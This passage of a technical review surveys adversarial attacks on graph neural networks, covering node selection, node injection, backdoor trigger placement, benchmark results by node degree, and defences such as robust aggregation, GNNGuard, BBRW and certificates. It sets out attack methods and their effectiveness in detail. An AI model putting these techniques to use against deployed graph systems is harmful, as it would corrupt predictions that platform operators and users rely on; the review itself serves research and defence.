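It is much less clear whether eigenvector centrality helps. The explanation step keeps one edge fewer than the budget, so with a budget of five sensors it keeps four edges. These touch at most eight sensors. If the edges are all connected, they touch at most five, and there is nothing to prune. Xaviar and Ardakanian compared six centralities for the pruning step on SJVAir, and eigenvector centrality gave the strongest attack at every budget from three to six sensors. Its lead over the next best was 4.4 points with three sensors but less than one point with four, five or six. These differences are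 hard to trust because the paper gives two results for the same attack with five sensors, 30.3% and 26.3%. The paper also doesn't compare the centralities with random pruning, so the benefit of using any centrality is unknown.

The attack was weaker when eigenvector centrality also replaced the explanation step. With six sensors, the target's accuracy was 37% when centrality alone chose them and 20% with both steps. This is expected because centrality does not depend on which sensor is the target. In addition, GDN's final layers, as written in the paper, combine the states of all the sensors, so a sensor could affect the target's forecast without being near it in the graph.

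On SJVAir, the smallest network, altering six well-chosen sensors lowered GDN's accuracy on the target to 25%, close to the 23% reached by altering every sensor except the target. The gap was larger on SWaT, where accuracy fell to 38% and 28%. Xaviar and Ardakanian acknowledge that some sensors would be harder to compromise than others, which would change the ranking.

### Where to attach a new node

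*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an earlier attack by Finkelshtein and colleagues that changes a target's label by altering the features of one other node. According to the paper, attackers rarely have the access needed to alter an existing node. The paper's own attack adds one new node, which on a social network only requires opening an account.

The attacker then has to decide where to connect the new node. A hub passes the new node's features on to many others, but the features of the hub's other neighbours dilute them. The table shows the influence of a single new node in the twelve-node graph, with two averaging layers, when the attacker connects it to one existing node.

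| New node attached to | Existing nodes it reaches | Largest influence on one of them | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| R | 4 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Leaf 1 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Leaf 7 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

If the model misclassifies any node that receives more than 0.04 of the new node's features, attaching to P causes seven errors, more than any other choice. If the threshold is 0.09, attaching to P causes none, while attaching to R causes four. Hubs are therefore good attachment points only when predictions are easy to change, as they are for nodes with small margins, which have low thresholds.

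For a single target, the natural choice is to attach the new node directly to it. A new node attached to leaf 1 has 4.5 times as much influence on leaf 1 as one attached to P. Recent attacks that learn what to inject are mostly designed around direct attachment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, allow one new node with a single edge to the target. Their reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, chooses only the new node's features. Restricting the edge also limits the effect on other predictions.

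Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, train an agent to choose a new node's features and edges. The agent queries the model for its scores and makes the new node resemble the average node of the target's second most likely class. The first edge must go to the target, so the agent chooses edges only when the budget allows more than one, and the main tests allow exactly one. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

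| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
| Best earlier attack | 48.0 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 81.2 |
| Lan and Yuan | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

The learned attack had the highest rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, reaching 94% against a GAT on Pubmed. The edge is fixed in these tests, so the attack's advantage can only come from better features. The rate rose with larger node and edge budgets, then levelled off. Lan and Yuan also removed three components of the method one at a time, but none of these tests replaced the agent's choice of extra edges with a random choice.

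Attackers who can connect the target to an existing node must also choose which node to use. DSEM, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe among earlier attacks, connects the target to the highest-degree node of the class the attacker wants predicted. Nettack tends to connect its target to low-degree nodes, according to *DeepInsight* (2021), which examined how attacks change a graph's properties. The GCN weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ help explain this, because they give the features of a new neighbour with three other neighbours more than four times the weight of those from one with 80. On the denser network of political blogs, where low-degree nodes are harder to find, Nettack tends to increase the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes.

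Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, tried an untargeted attack that attaches new nodes to hubs. In a locally private GNN, each person's device adds random noise to their features and label before sending them to the server, and the model reduces the noise by averaging over neighbourhoods. The attacker can't see the private data, so they give the new nodes random features and labels. They connect each new node to one of the highest-degree nodes, hoping the hub will spread the noise before and during training.

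Attaching new nodes with random features to hubs had little effect on any of four networks. In one setting on Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 75.2% when the attacker added 10% more nodes and 75.7% with 50% more. Varun and colleagues attribute the failure to the random features and to the noise already in the data. Another likely cause is that each hub gains only one new neighbour among many, so the new node's effect is diluted.

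Changing the labels of existing high-degree nodes worked much better. In the same setting, accuracy was 67.9% with 10% of labels changed and 38.3% with 50%. But Varun and colleagues did not compare high-degree nodes with other nodes in either attack. Wrong labels on half of a network would damage training wherever they were, and random features might have failed anywhere too.

### Connections aligned with the model's outputs

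*PEANUT* instead chooses connections to maximise the change in the model's outputs. The attacker adds nodes after training and needs only one query to plan the attack. They can see the model's output for every existing node, but not its parameters.

The derivation assumes a two-layer GCN without ReLUs or self-loops, and new nodes whose features are all zero. A new node then has nothing of its own to send. In the first layer, it collects features from the nodes it is connected to, and in the second it sends the mixture back to them. If the matrix $B$ holds the weights of the new connections, with one row per existing node and one column per new node, the outputs change by

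$$\Delta Z = B B^{\top} X W$$

The budget limits the sum of the squared weights in $B$ to $\Delta^2$. The best choice is

$$B = \Delta\, u\, v^{\top}$$

where $u$ is the leading eigenvector of $(XW)(XW)^{\top}$ and $v$ is any vector of length 1. Each entry of that matrix measures how similar two nodes' transformed features are. The eigenvector gives the most weight to nodes that lie far along the direction most nodes share. The new nodes then mix signals that reinforce each other, and the mixture comes back as strongly as possible.

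The attacker doesn't know $W$, so the practical version uses the outputs $Z$ in place of $XW$. If the model output a single number for each node, the weight of a connection to a node would be proportional to that node's number. The attack drops negative weights and gives every new node the same connections. This eigenvector is computed from the model's outputs, so it is unrelated to eigenvector centrality, which is computed from the adjacency matrix.

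The budget limits the sum of squared edge weights, so many weak edges can have more total weight than a few strong ones. One edge of weight 1 uses as much of the budget as 100 edges of weight 0.1, which have ten times the total weight. The attack therefore connects each new node weakly to a large part of the graph instead of picking a few attachment points. It requires a model that accepts weighted edges.

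The paper compares this rule with four others under the same limits. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for a GCN without ReLUs when the attacker adds 5% more nodes.

| Connections weighted by | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvector of the outputs | 41.6 | 8.9 | 35.5 |
| Random numbers | 33.3 | 6.4 | 29.4 |
| Degree | 10.6 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| Betweenness | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
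| Eigenvector centrality | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Random weights do 72% to 83% as much damage as the eigenvector rule. With 1% more nodes, they do more damage than that rule on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, although the drops on Cora and Citeseer are below one point for both. Eigenvector centrality and betweenness probably fail because they concentrate the weight on a few hubs, when spreading it would make better use of the budget. Random weights also did more damage than four earlier injection attacks on Cora and Pubmed at the 5% budget. This suggests that being able to use many weak edges matters more than aligning them with the outputs.

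The damage also depends heavily on how a model combines messages. When 5% more nodes were added to Cora, GraphSAGE lost only 3 points with its usual averaging over neighbours, but 49 when it summed messages instead. GIN, another GNN, normally sums messages and lost 52 points, but only 5 with averaging. Averaging protects a model only if the new nodes have no features. When they had random positive features, GraphSAGE lost 55 points with the eigenvector rule and 52 with random weights, so the choice of connections hardly mattered.

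The attack also works on tasks other than node classification. On five datasets where a GIN predicts a chemical property of a whole molecule, adding five nodes per molecule always increased the error. On ZINC, the error rose from 0.73 to 1.75, compared with 1.61 for random weights. The eigenvector rule increased the error most on three of the five datasets and second least on the other two. Accuracy also fell on six datasets where the model classifies whole graphs, but a larger budget didn't always reduce it further, since moving the outputs further can strengthen the correct class as easily as a wrong one.

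Traffic forecasting suits the attack better in one respect, because its models take weighted edges as input. The table shows the increase in mean absolute error at the largest budget.

| Road network | Error without attack | Eigenvector of the outputs | Random | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY (325 nodes) | 1.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| PEMSD7(M) (228 nodes) | 3.24 | 5.16 | 3.48 | 4.92 |
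| PEMSD7(L) (1,026 nodes) | 3.49 | 2.28 | 5.21 | 6.22 |

Degree does best on two of the three networks. On the largest network, the eigenvector rule does less than half as much damage as random weights. The rule is not guaranteed to be optimal for the forecasting model, which is very different from the linear GCN used to derive the rule.

### Where to put a backdoor trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them all the same false label. The trained model then predicts that label for inputs that contain the trigger and behaves normally on the rest. On a graph, the trigger can be a small subgraph or a set of values for some of a node's features.

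*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) used explanation methods to choose which part of a graph, or which features of a node, to replace with the trigger. It concluded that attackers can use the least important parts, which makes the trigger harder to detect. *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) compared the most and least important features. It used GNNExplainer to rank each node's features by their importance to a clean model's prediction. The trigger replaced either the most important or the least important 5% of features, about 72 words in Cora. The trigger and the attacker's false label were given to 10% of the training nodes, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of test nodes with the trigger that received the attacker's label.

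| Trigger placed in | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GAT, Cora | GAT, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 90.1 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Least important features | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Accuracy on clean nodes fell by less than one point in every case. Placing the trigger in the least important features worked better each time, but the difference was large only for the GCN on Cora. In that case, every node on which the attack failed kept its original label. Xu, Abad and Picek suggest that a model trained with triggers in the most important features also learns to recognise the original pattern in those features, and that this pattern then competes with the trigger.

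These tests don't include a trigger in random features, so they can't show whether using an explanation method improves the attack. They also concern the importance of features within a node, and the poisoned nodes were a random sample, so the results don't show whether a trigger works better in hubs or in ordinary nodes.

### Which tests isolate placement

The attacks use "influence" in different senses, and few of the experiments vary placement alone.

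| Attack | What placement is based on | Test of placement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, indirect | Nearness to the target | None, since the attacker nodes are random |
| BETA | Effect on the target's prediction, then eigenvector centrality | Yes, against Nettack's choice, but not against random pruning |
| Lan and Yuan | A required edge to the target | None in the main tests |
| Varun and colleagues, new nodes | Degree, for reach | None |
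| *PEANUT* | Total movement of the outputs | Yes, against random weights and three centralities |
| Backdoor triggers, 2023 | Importance of a feature to the node's own prediction | Most against least important, with no random choice |

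## Influential nodes, vulnerable nodes and the reliability of the evidence

In the twelve-node graph, P is one of the best nodes to alter (high influence), and its own prediction is one of the hardest to change (low vulnerability). Influence and vulnerability are easy to confuse because a paper may call hubs "important" for attackers and "robust" against them without saying whether the hub is the node being altered or the target. Both properties come from averaging over neighbours, but they depend on the degrees of different nodes.

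### Two effects of averaging

After one averaging layer, the total influence of node $i$ on its neighbours, whose degrees are $k_j$, is

$$\sum_{j \sim i} \frac{1}{k_j + 1}$$

A higher degree adds terms to this sum, but the size of each term depends on the neighbour's degree. Conversely, altering one neighbour moves node $i$ by $1/(k_i+1)$, which depends only on $i$'s own degree.

A hub with 100 neighbours has a total influence of 50 if those neighbours have no other connections, because each gives the hub half of its weight. If each neighbour also has 100 neighbours, the hub's total influence is only 100/101. In both cases, altering one neighbour moves the hub by 1/101. A hub is therefore both influential and hard to change when its neighbours have few other connections, as P's do. In a network where every node has 100 neighbours, all nodes are hard to change and none has much influence.

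This asymmetry remains under the standard GCN weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, even though P and leaf 1 give each other the same weight, 0.22. P's weights add up to 1.45 and leaf 1's to 0.77, so leaf 1 supplies 15% of P's total, while P supplies 28% of leaf 1's. If a hub's neighbours mostly point to the same class, the hub's margin grows with its total weight, and a single neighbour still has little effect.

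That condition matters. A hub whose neighbours are evenly split between two classes may have a margin close to zero, and one altered neighbour could then tip it. The threshold that Ma and colleagues defined in 2021, a node's margin divided by the perturbation's effect, keeps this kind of robustness separate from influence. They also trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting weights and estimated the thresholds of a small random sample of documents. Each document's threshold varied considerably between models. Vulnerability therefore depends on the trained model as well as the graph. (In most cases, higher positive thresholds were less common than lower ones, as the guarantee for greedy selection requires.)

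### How the 2026 benchmark works

The largest test of vulnerability is the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which comprises 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to choose model settings and 98,960 to evaluate attacks. It compares Nettack, five other published attacks and a simple baseline of its own. Its six datasets are the three citation networks, two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and ogbn-arxiv. Linked nodes usually share a class in the citation networks (homophily) but often belong to different classes in the Wikipedia networks (heterophily).

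In the main tests, the attacks are targeted and grey-box, and each can add or delete between one and five edges per target. For each of five random splits of the data, Ngo and colleagues first tune the victim on clean validation data, as a company would before deploying a model. They also tune the surrogate models that the attacks use. They then train the victim three times and attack 50 correctly classified nodes each time:

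- the 10 with the highest degrees
- the 10 with the lowest degrees
- the 10 with the largest margins
- the 10 with the smallest margins
- 10 chosen at random

Most earlier studies followed Nettack's choice of targets, which uses margins and random selection but ignores degree. Many also attacked models with fixed settings. Tuning the victim model changed misclassification rates by 5.2 percentage points on average. The changes ranged from a fall of 16.4 points to a rise of 19.1, so skipping tuning can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

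### Degree and attack success

The table shows how often three of the strongest attacks changed a prediction, averaged over four undefended models. The last column gives the weight an averaging layer would assign to one newly connected neighbour.

| Target's degree | Misclassified, Cora (%) | Misclassified, Citeseer (%) | Weight of one new neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 | 33 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 | 20 |
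| 5 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 | 10 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 | 8 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 | 7 |
| 15 | 18 | 1 | 6 |

Attack success falls as the target's degree rises, roughly as expected from dilution. The increases at degrees 10 and 12 may be noise, since the standard deviation for degree 12 in Cora is 41 points. The gap was even larger in a smaller test that altered features instead of edges, where attacks succeeded on 95% of low-degree targets and 12% of high-degree ones.

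Ngo and colleagues report that including degree in the choice of targets lowered attack success by an average of 9.80 percentage points, which the paper writes as 9.80%. For example, one attack misclassifies 32.13% of the benchmark's targets in Cora, and the listed difference is −10.87. Subtracting that difference gives exactly 43% for targets chosen without degree, so the relative fall is about a quarter. Round numbers like this also come from other entries and would be unlikely if the listed differences were relative. The average drop was 15.0 points on Pubmed, 7.5 on Citeseer and 6.9 on Cora.

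The drop would be larger in a study with more hubs among its targets. It also depends on the attacker's budget. Five edge changes are five times as many as a degree-1 node's original edges, but a small fraction of a hub's edges. The benchmark therefore shows only that hubs are harder to change with a fixed number of edits, not that they resist an attacker whose budget grows with the target's degree.

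Ngo and colleagues infer that attacks may work poorly on real networks, where average degrees are much higher than in Cora, but their results on Squirrel complicate this inference. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node, compared with two in Cora, yet the best attack on its GCN changed the predictions for 70% of targets with a single edge. One possible reason is that Squirrel's linked pages often have different labels, which leaves even well-connected nodes with small margins. Another is that the tuned GCNs could use sums or maxima instead of averages, so the influence of new neighbours may not have been diluted. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations.

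### A baseline based on degree and features

The benchmark's simple attack, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate or gradients. For each change, it chooses with equal probability whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target and connects the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's original neighbours and removes the edge to the one with the highest feature score, which is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and all of its own neighbours.

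The table compares this baseline with the best of the other six attacks when each may change one edge after training. The defended model is GNNGuard on the citation networks and RUNG on the Wikipedia networks. Both defences reduce the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Network | GCN, baseline (%) | GCN, best other attack (%) | Defended, baseline (%) | Defended, best other attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
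| Cora | 13.2 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Citeseer | 15.2 | 34.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Pubmed | 10.9 | 35.9 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Squirrel | 24.9 | 69.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Chameleon | 21.9 | 62.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The baseline does much worse than the best attack against the undefended GCN but about as well against the defended models, partly because no attack achieves much against these defences. On the defended models, the attacks differ by around two points or less, while the standard deviations are mostly between two and five.

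The baseline's results against other defences are more convincing. In one set of 45 comparisons on the citation networks, it was the strongest attack in 19 when the edges changed after training and in 18 when they changed before. It was the strongest in 26 of 30 comparisons against GRAND, which trains on randomly altered versions of the graph. It was always the weakest attack against a defence that deletes edges between documents with few words in common. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences built to stop optimised attacks may miss simpler changes.

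The baseline beat random edge changes in 84% of settings, by about five points on average, so degree and features provide some useful information. In many settings, a version that only added edges did better than one that only deleted them. The high-degree node here is a source of messages, so this result concerns a hub's influence, whereas the main degree results concern its vulnerability.

### The same selection methods in three papers

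The benchmark doesn't test methods for choosing which nodes' features to alter. The main evidence on those methods comes from two papers by Ma and colleagues and a rerun by Yang and colleagues, who used the older methods as comparisons for GAIM. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on Pubmed of the JK-Net that takes the largest value across layers. The attacker can't choose the 10% of nodes with the highest degrees.

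| Nodes chosen by | Ma and colleagues, 2020 | Ma and colleagues, 2021 | Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Random choice | 75.4 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| Degree | 63.3 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
| PageRank | 71.2 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| Betweenness | 66.2 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| RWCS | 70.7 | 73.0 | 82.3 |
| GC-RWCS | 60.6 | 56.7 | 83.8 |
| InfMax-Unif | Not tested | 55.6 | 83.9 |

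GC-RWCS originally beat every simple centrality, but in the rerun it sometimes does less damage than random choice. On Pubmed, random choice beats GC-RWCS for all three models, by 0.8 points for the GCN and 12.8 for GAT. On Cora, random choice is ahead for two models, but only by half a point. On Citeseer, GC-RWCS still beats random choice for every model and does at least as well as degree.

Counting every combination of citation network, model and degree cap gives a clearer picture.

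| Comparison | Ma and colleagues, 2020 | Ma and colleagues, 2021 | Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree beats random choice | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 9 |
| GC-RWCS beats random choice | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| GC-RWCS beats degree | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 3 of 9 |

The most consistent result is that choosing the permitted nodes with the highest degrees does more damage than choosing permitted nodes at random. The advantage of GC-RWCS over choosing by degree is much less certain. The papers from 2020 and 2021 share two authors, the datasets and most of the set-up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

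### What might explain the reversal

Depth is the most obvious difference, but depth alone can't explain the results. The JK-Nets have seven layers in the papers by Ma and colleagues and two in the rerun, while GC-RWCS scores nodes with four-step walks. However, the GCN and GAT that Ma and colleagues attacked in 2021 also have two layers, and GC-RWCS beat both degree and random choice on them. On Pubmed, it reduced the GCN's accuracy to 70.4%, compared with 73.2% for degree and 79.1% for random choice. In the rerun, a two-layer GCN's accuracy was 82.1% under GC-RWCS, 74.3% under degree and 81.3% under random choice.

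All three papers use 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the split doesn't explain it either. Yang and colleagues use a smaller version of Cora, with 2,485 nodes instead of 2,708, but their Pubmed has the usual number.

The feature changes are a more plausible cause, though some evidence counts against them too. Ma and colleagues shifted each chosen feature by 1 in 2020 and by 10 in 2021, when they also switched from the attacked model's gradients to those of 20 substitute models. The 2021 paper reports results for both set-ups, and the order of the methods is almost the same. Yang and colleagues also used 20 substitutes and state that they kept the original parameters. If their changes were much smaller, the ranking could differ, but the changes were not simply too weak to have an effect, because choosing nodes by degree did nearly as much damage in their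 rerun as in the earlier papers.

Yang and colleagues may also have computed the random-walk scores differently, which would affect RWCS, GC-RWCS and the InfMax methods. In both papers by Ma and colleagues, RWCS and PageRank, which are closely related scores, cause nearly the same damage. In the rerun, they differ by 12 points for the JK-Net on Pubmed and by 20 for GAT. Both use the same feature changes, so the gap must come from which nodes they selected. Comparing the lists of selected nodes would test this conjecture directly.

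The rerun is a useful check because a different team did it. However, the team did it to provide comparisons for a new attack, not as a dedicated replication. A replication would involve running the original and new code on the same trained models, then changing one part of the set-up at a time.

### Tests that are still missing

The main attacks of 2021 could not occur in real documents, because they shift Cora's 0-or-1 features by 10. The size of the change can also affect how selection methods rank. Ma and colleagues found that plain RWCS sometimes beat InfMax-Unif when changes were very small, although InfMax-Unif otherwise did better. GAIM's ablation separated the effect of node choice from the effect of feature changes, but only for GAIM itself. A fair test would combine every selection method with every way of changing features and keep the features within their valid range.

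Evidence is also lacking for heterophilous graphs. The rule in GC-RWCS against selecting neighbours relies partly on homophily, and none of the three papers on selection methods tests it on Chameleon or Squirrel. The benchmark's results for edge attacks suggest that attack rankings may not carry over to heterophilous graphs. Nettack has the best average rank on the undefended citation networks, 1.6 out of seven, but falls to 5.5 on the Wikipedia networks. A misclassification rate of 0% can also be misleading on these networks. GNNGuard achieves it on Chameleon under every attack by deleting all the edges, which leaves a model that doesn't use the graph.

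There is little evidence from larger graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three attacks and two models within their limit of 120 hours per run, and they used a single data split. With one edge changed, a GCN misclassified 37% of targets under the best attack and 16% under the simple baseline.

All four papers attack models that the researchers trained themselves on public datasets. None tests a deployed system, where an attacker might see only part of the graph and the operator could notice the altered accounts. The papers report accuracy losses under laboratory conditions and do not estimate how often such an attack would succeed against a working platform.

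## Limiting how much any node can influence

A model can defend against these attacks by limiting how far any single neighbour can move a node's state, or by giving less weight to edges that look suspicious or are easy to fake. A certificate can prove that no permitted change will flip a prediction. An operator can also keep attackers away from influential nodes, or look for signs of tampering.

### Aggregation that resists outliers

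With averaging, one neighbour with extreme values can move a node's state arbitrarily far. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replace the average with a soft medoid. The medoid of a set of points is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The soft medoid is a weighted average that favours such central points:

$$t(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_q\|\big)}$$

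A temperature $T$ near zero gives the medoid, and a very high one gives the ordinary mean. At any finite temperature, an attacker must control at least half of the inputs to move the result arbitrarily far, which is the best possible threshold. Geisler and colleagues prove the same for a soft version of the median in their 2021 paper on large graphs.

In the twelve-node graph, suppose every node's state is 0 and the attacker changes P's to 3. Averaging moves leaf 1 to 1, but the soft medoid with $T = 1$ moves it only to 0.07. If the attacker also changes Q's state to 3, two of leaf 1's three inputs are now 3, and the soft medoid moves leaf 1 to 2.93, while averaging moves it to 2. Leaf 7 has only two inputs, itself and R, so changing R's state to 3 moves it to 1.5 under either method. Robust aggregation therefore nearly eliminates P's influence when P is changed alone, but it increases the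 combined influence of P and Q and doesn't protect R's leaves. It also undermines greedy selection, because the second hub now adds far more than the first.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann measured the benefit with randomized smoothing. This technique classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and predicts the most common class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, adding or removing a few edges provably can't change the prediction. The table shows how many added edges the guarantee covers, averaged over correctly classified nodes.

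| Model | Cora-ML, edges covered | Cora-ML, clean accuracy (%) | Citeseer, edges covered | Citeseer, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 82.3 | 0.16 | 71.0 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 1$ | 0.66 | 82.3 | 0.45 | 71.1 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 0.5$ | 0.79 | 79.5 | 0.69 | 70.9 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 0.2$ | 0.89 | 77.0 | 0.89 | 70.2 |

The relative gains are large, but even the best model is guaranteed to withstand less than one edge change on average. The soft medoid versions also use graph diffusion, which links nodes that short random walks connect. Diffusion gives low-degree nodes more inputs, and without it the soft medoid helps them little. The settings that improved robustness to edge changes made the model less robust than a GCN to feature changes, which is a drawback against feature attacks such as those of Ma and colleagues. Other settings improved robustness to both.

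### Discounting dissimilar neighbours

Attackers who add edges often connect nodes with little in common. Jaccard-GCN, an early defence, deletes edges between nodes with too few shared features before training. The defence in *GNNGuard* (2020) repeats the check at every layer, using the cosine similarity between the two nodes' current states. It prunes the least similar neighbours and weights the messages from the rest. Pruning many edges at once can destabilise training, so each layer retains part of the previous layer's weights:

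$$\omega_{uv}^{(l)} = m\,\omega_{uv}^{(l-1)} + (1-m)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{(l)}$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{(l)}$ is the new similarity-based weight for the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $m$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. If a hub's features changed drastically, its edges to all its neighbours would lose weight. But an attacker who makes a smaller change, or connects to similar nodes, can keep most of that weight. The method also depends on homophily, so it is poorly suited to networks such as Chameleon.

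### Giving outgoing links more weight

An attacker can easily create accounts that follow a target, but has to hijack the target's account to change whom it follows. Since a GCN that uses only outgoing links is still open to indirect attacks, Hou and colleagues propose the biased bidirectional random walk (BBRW), which uses both directions with different weights:

$$A_\beta = \beta A + (1-\beta)A^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{A}_\beta = D_\beta^{-1} A_\beta$$

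In this directed graph, $A_{ij} = 1$ if node $i$ links to node $j$. The diagonal matrix $D_\beta$ contains the row sums of $A_\beta$, written $D_i$ for node $i$. Setting $\beta = 1$ uses only outgoing links, and setting $\beta = 0.5$ ignores link direction.

Suppose target $t$ links to $z$ and the model has two layers. The attacker can link a node $x$ directly to $t$, or add a link from $z$ to a node they control. The resulting influence on $t$ is

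$$\text{direct: } \frac{1-\beta}{D_t}\Big(\frac{1}{D_t}+\frac{1}{D_x}\Big), \qquad \text{indirect: } \frac{\beta^2}{D_t D_z}$$

Raising $\beta$ weakens the direct route and strengthens the indirect one. The stronger of the two is as weak as possible when they are equal, which gives

$$\beta^* = \sqrt{k^2+2k}-k, \qquad k = \frac{D_z}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{D_t}+\frac{1}{D_x}\Big)$$

If all three row sums are equal, $k = 1$ and $\beta^* = 0.73$. If $z$ has many links, they dilute the indirect attack and $\beta^*$ moves closer to 1. Hou and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets of three nodes from Cora-ML and found a median $\beta^*$ of 0.79, close to the value of 0.8 that worked best in tests. The formula is approximate because it treats $k$ as fixed, even though the row sums also depend on $\beta$.

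At $\beta = 0.79$, an account that the target follows has almost four times the weight of one that follows the target. This limits what fake followers can do, but it also increases the influence of popular accounts on their followers, so an attacker who hijacked a celebrity's account could do more damage.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 published defences and attacked seven popular ones, including GNNGuard and the soft median. Almost all earlier evaluations had used attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Adaptive attacks, which exploit full knowledge of the defence, lowered a summary score of robustness across attack budgets by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned in the same way.

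SVD-GCN failed worst. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only the matrix's main patterns, and its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attack changed 2% of the edges. The team took about three days to develop a first working attack on it, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

Different defences also had different weak points. Adding edges to high-degree nodes worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, probably because such edges fit the patterns that the approximation keeps. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard and the soft median. A defence can therefore change which nodes and edges are most useful to an attacker, so a ranking computed for an undefended GCN may not hold for a defended model.

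Hou and colleagues later ran adaptive tests on newer defences as well as BBRW. The table gives percentage accuracy on the targets when the attacker could change as many links as the target originally had. Transferred attacks were designed for an ordinary GCN.

| Model | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, transferred | Cora-ML, adaptive | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only, no graph | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
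| GCN | 89.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 59.0 | 4.5 |
| GNNGuard | 90.0 | 75.0 | 28.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Soft median | 91.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 61.5 | 26.0 |
| RUNG | 92.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| GCN with BBRW | 90.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 61.5 | 20.5 |
| Soft median with BBRW | 92.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 48.0 |

GNNGuard does well under the transferred attack but loses most of that advantage under the adaptive one. Of the models that use the graph, BBRW combined with the soft median does best on both datasets, though on Citeseer it does slightly worse than a model that ignores the graph. The test also favours BBRW, because it bars the attacker from changing the target's outgoing links. In a separate test, BBRW helped less as the attacker could change more of those links.

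For RUNG and three other recent defences, the adaptive attack removed only one to three points more than the transferred attack at budgets of 25%, 50% and 100% of the target's links. These defences may be harder to circumvent, or the adaptive attack may have missed their weaknesses.

Defences differ in how they affect clean accuracy. BBRW changed it by −3 to +2.5 points, well within the variation between data splits. Lowering the soft medoid's temperature reduced it by five points on Cora-ML. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no general trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness across models, and those with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust.

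Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks tailored to a defence's core mechanism from their 2026 benchmark, arguing that attackers and defenders usually don't know each other's methods. The low attack success rates against GNNGuard in that benchmark therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Certificates for models based on PageRank

A failed attack can't rule out a better one, whereas a certificate proves that no attack within stated limits will succeed. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certify a model that first computes logits $H_u$ for each node from its own features. The model then averages them using personalized PageRank, in which the random walker always jumps back to the node being classified. If $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time that a walker based at $v$ spends at $u$, the margin of class $y$ over class $k$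 is

$$\sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{u,y} - H_{u,k}\big)$$

Changing edges affects only the shares $\pi_v(u)$. If the smallest margin over all permitted graphs is positive for every wrong class, no permitted change can flip the prediction.

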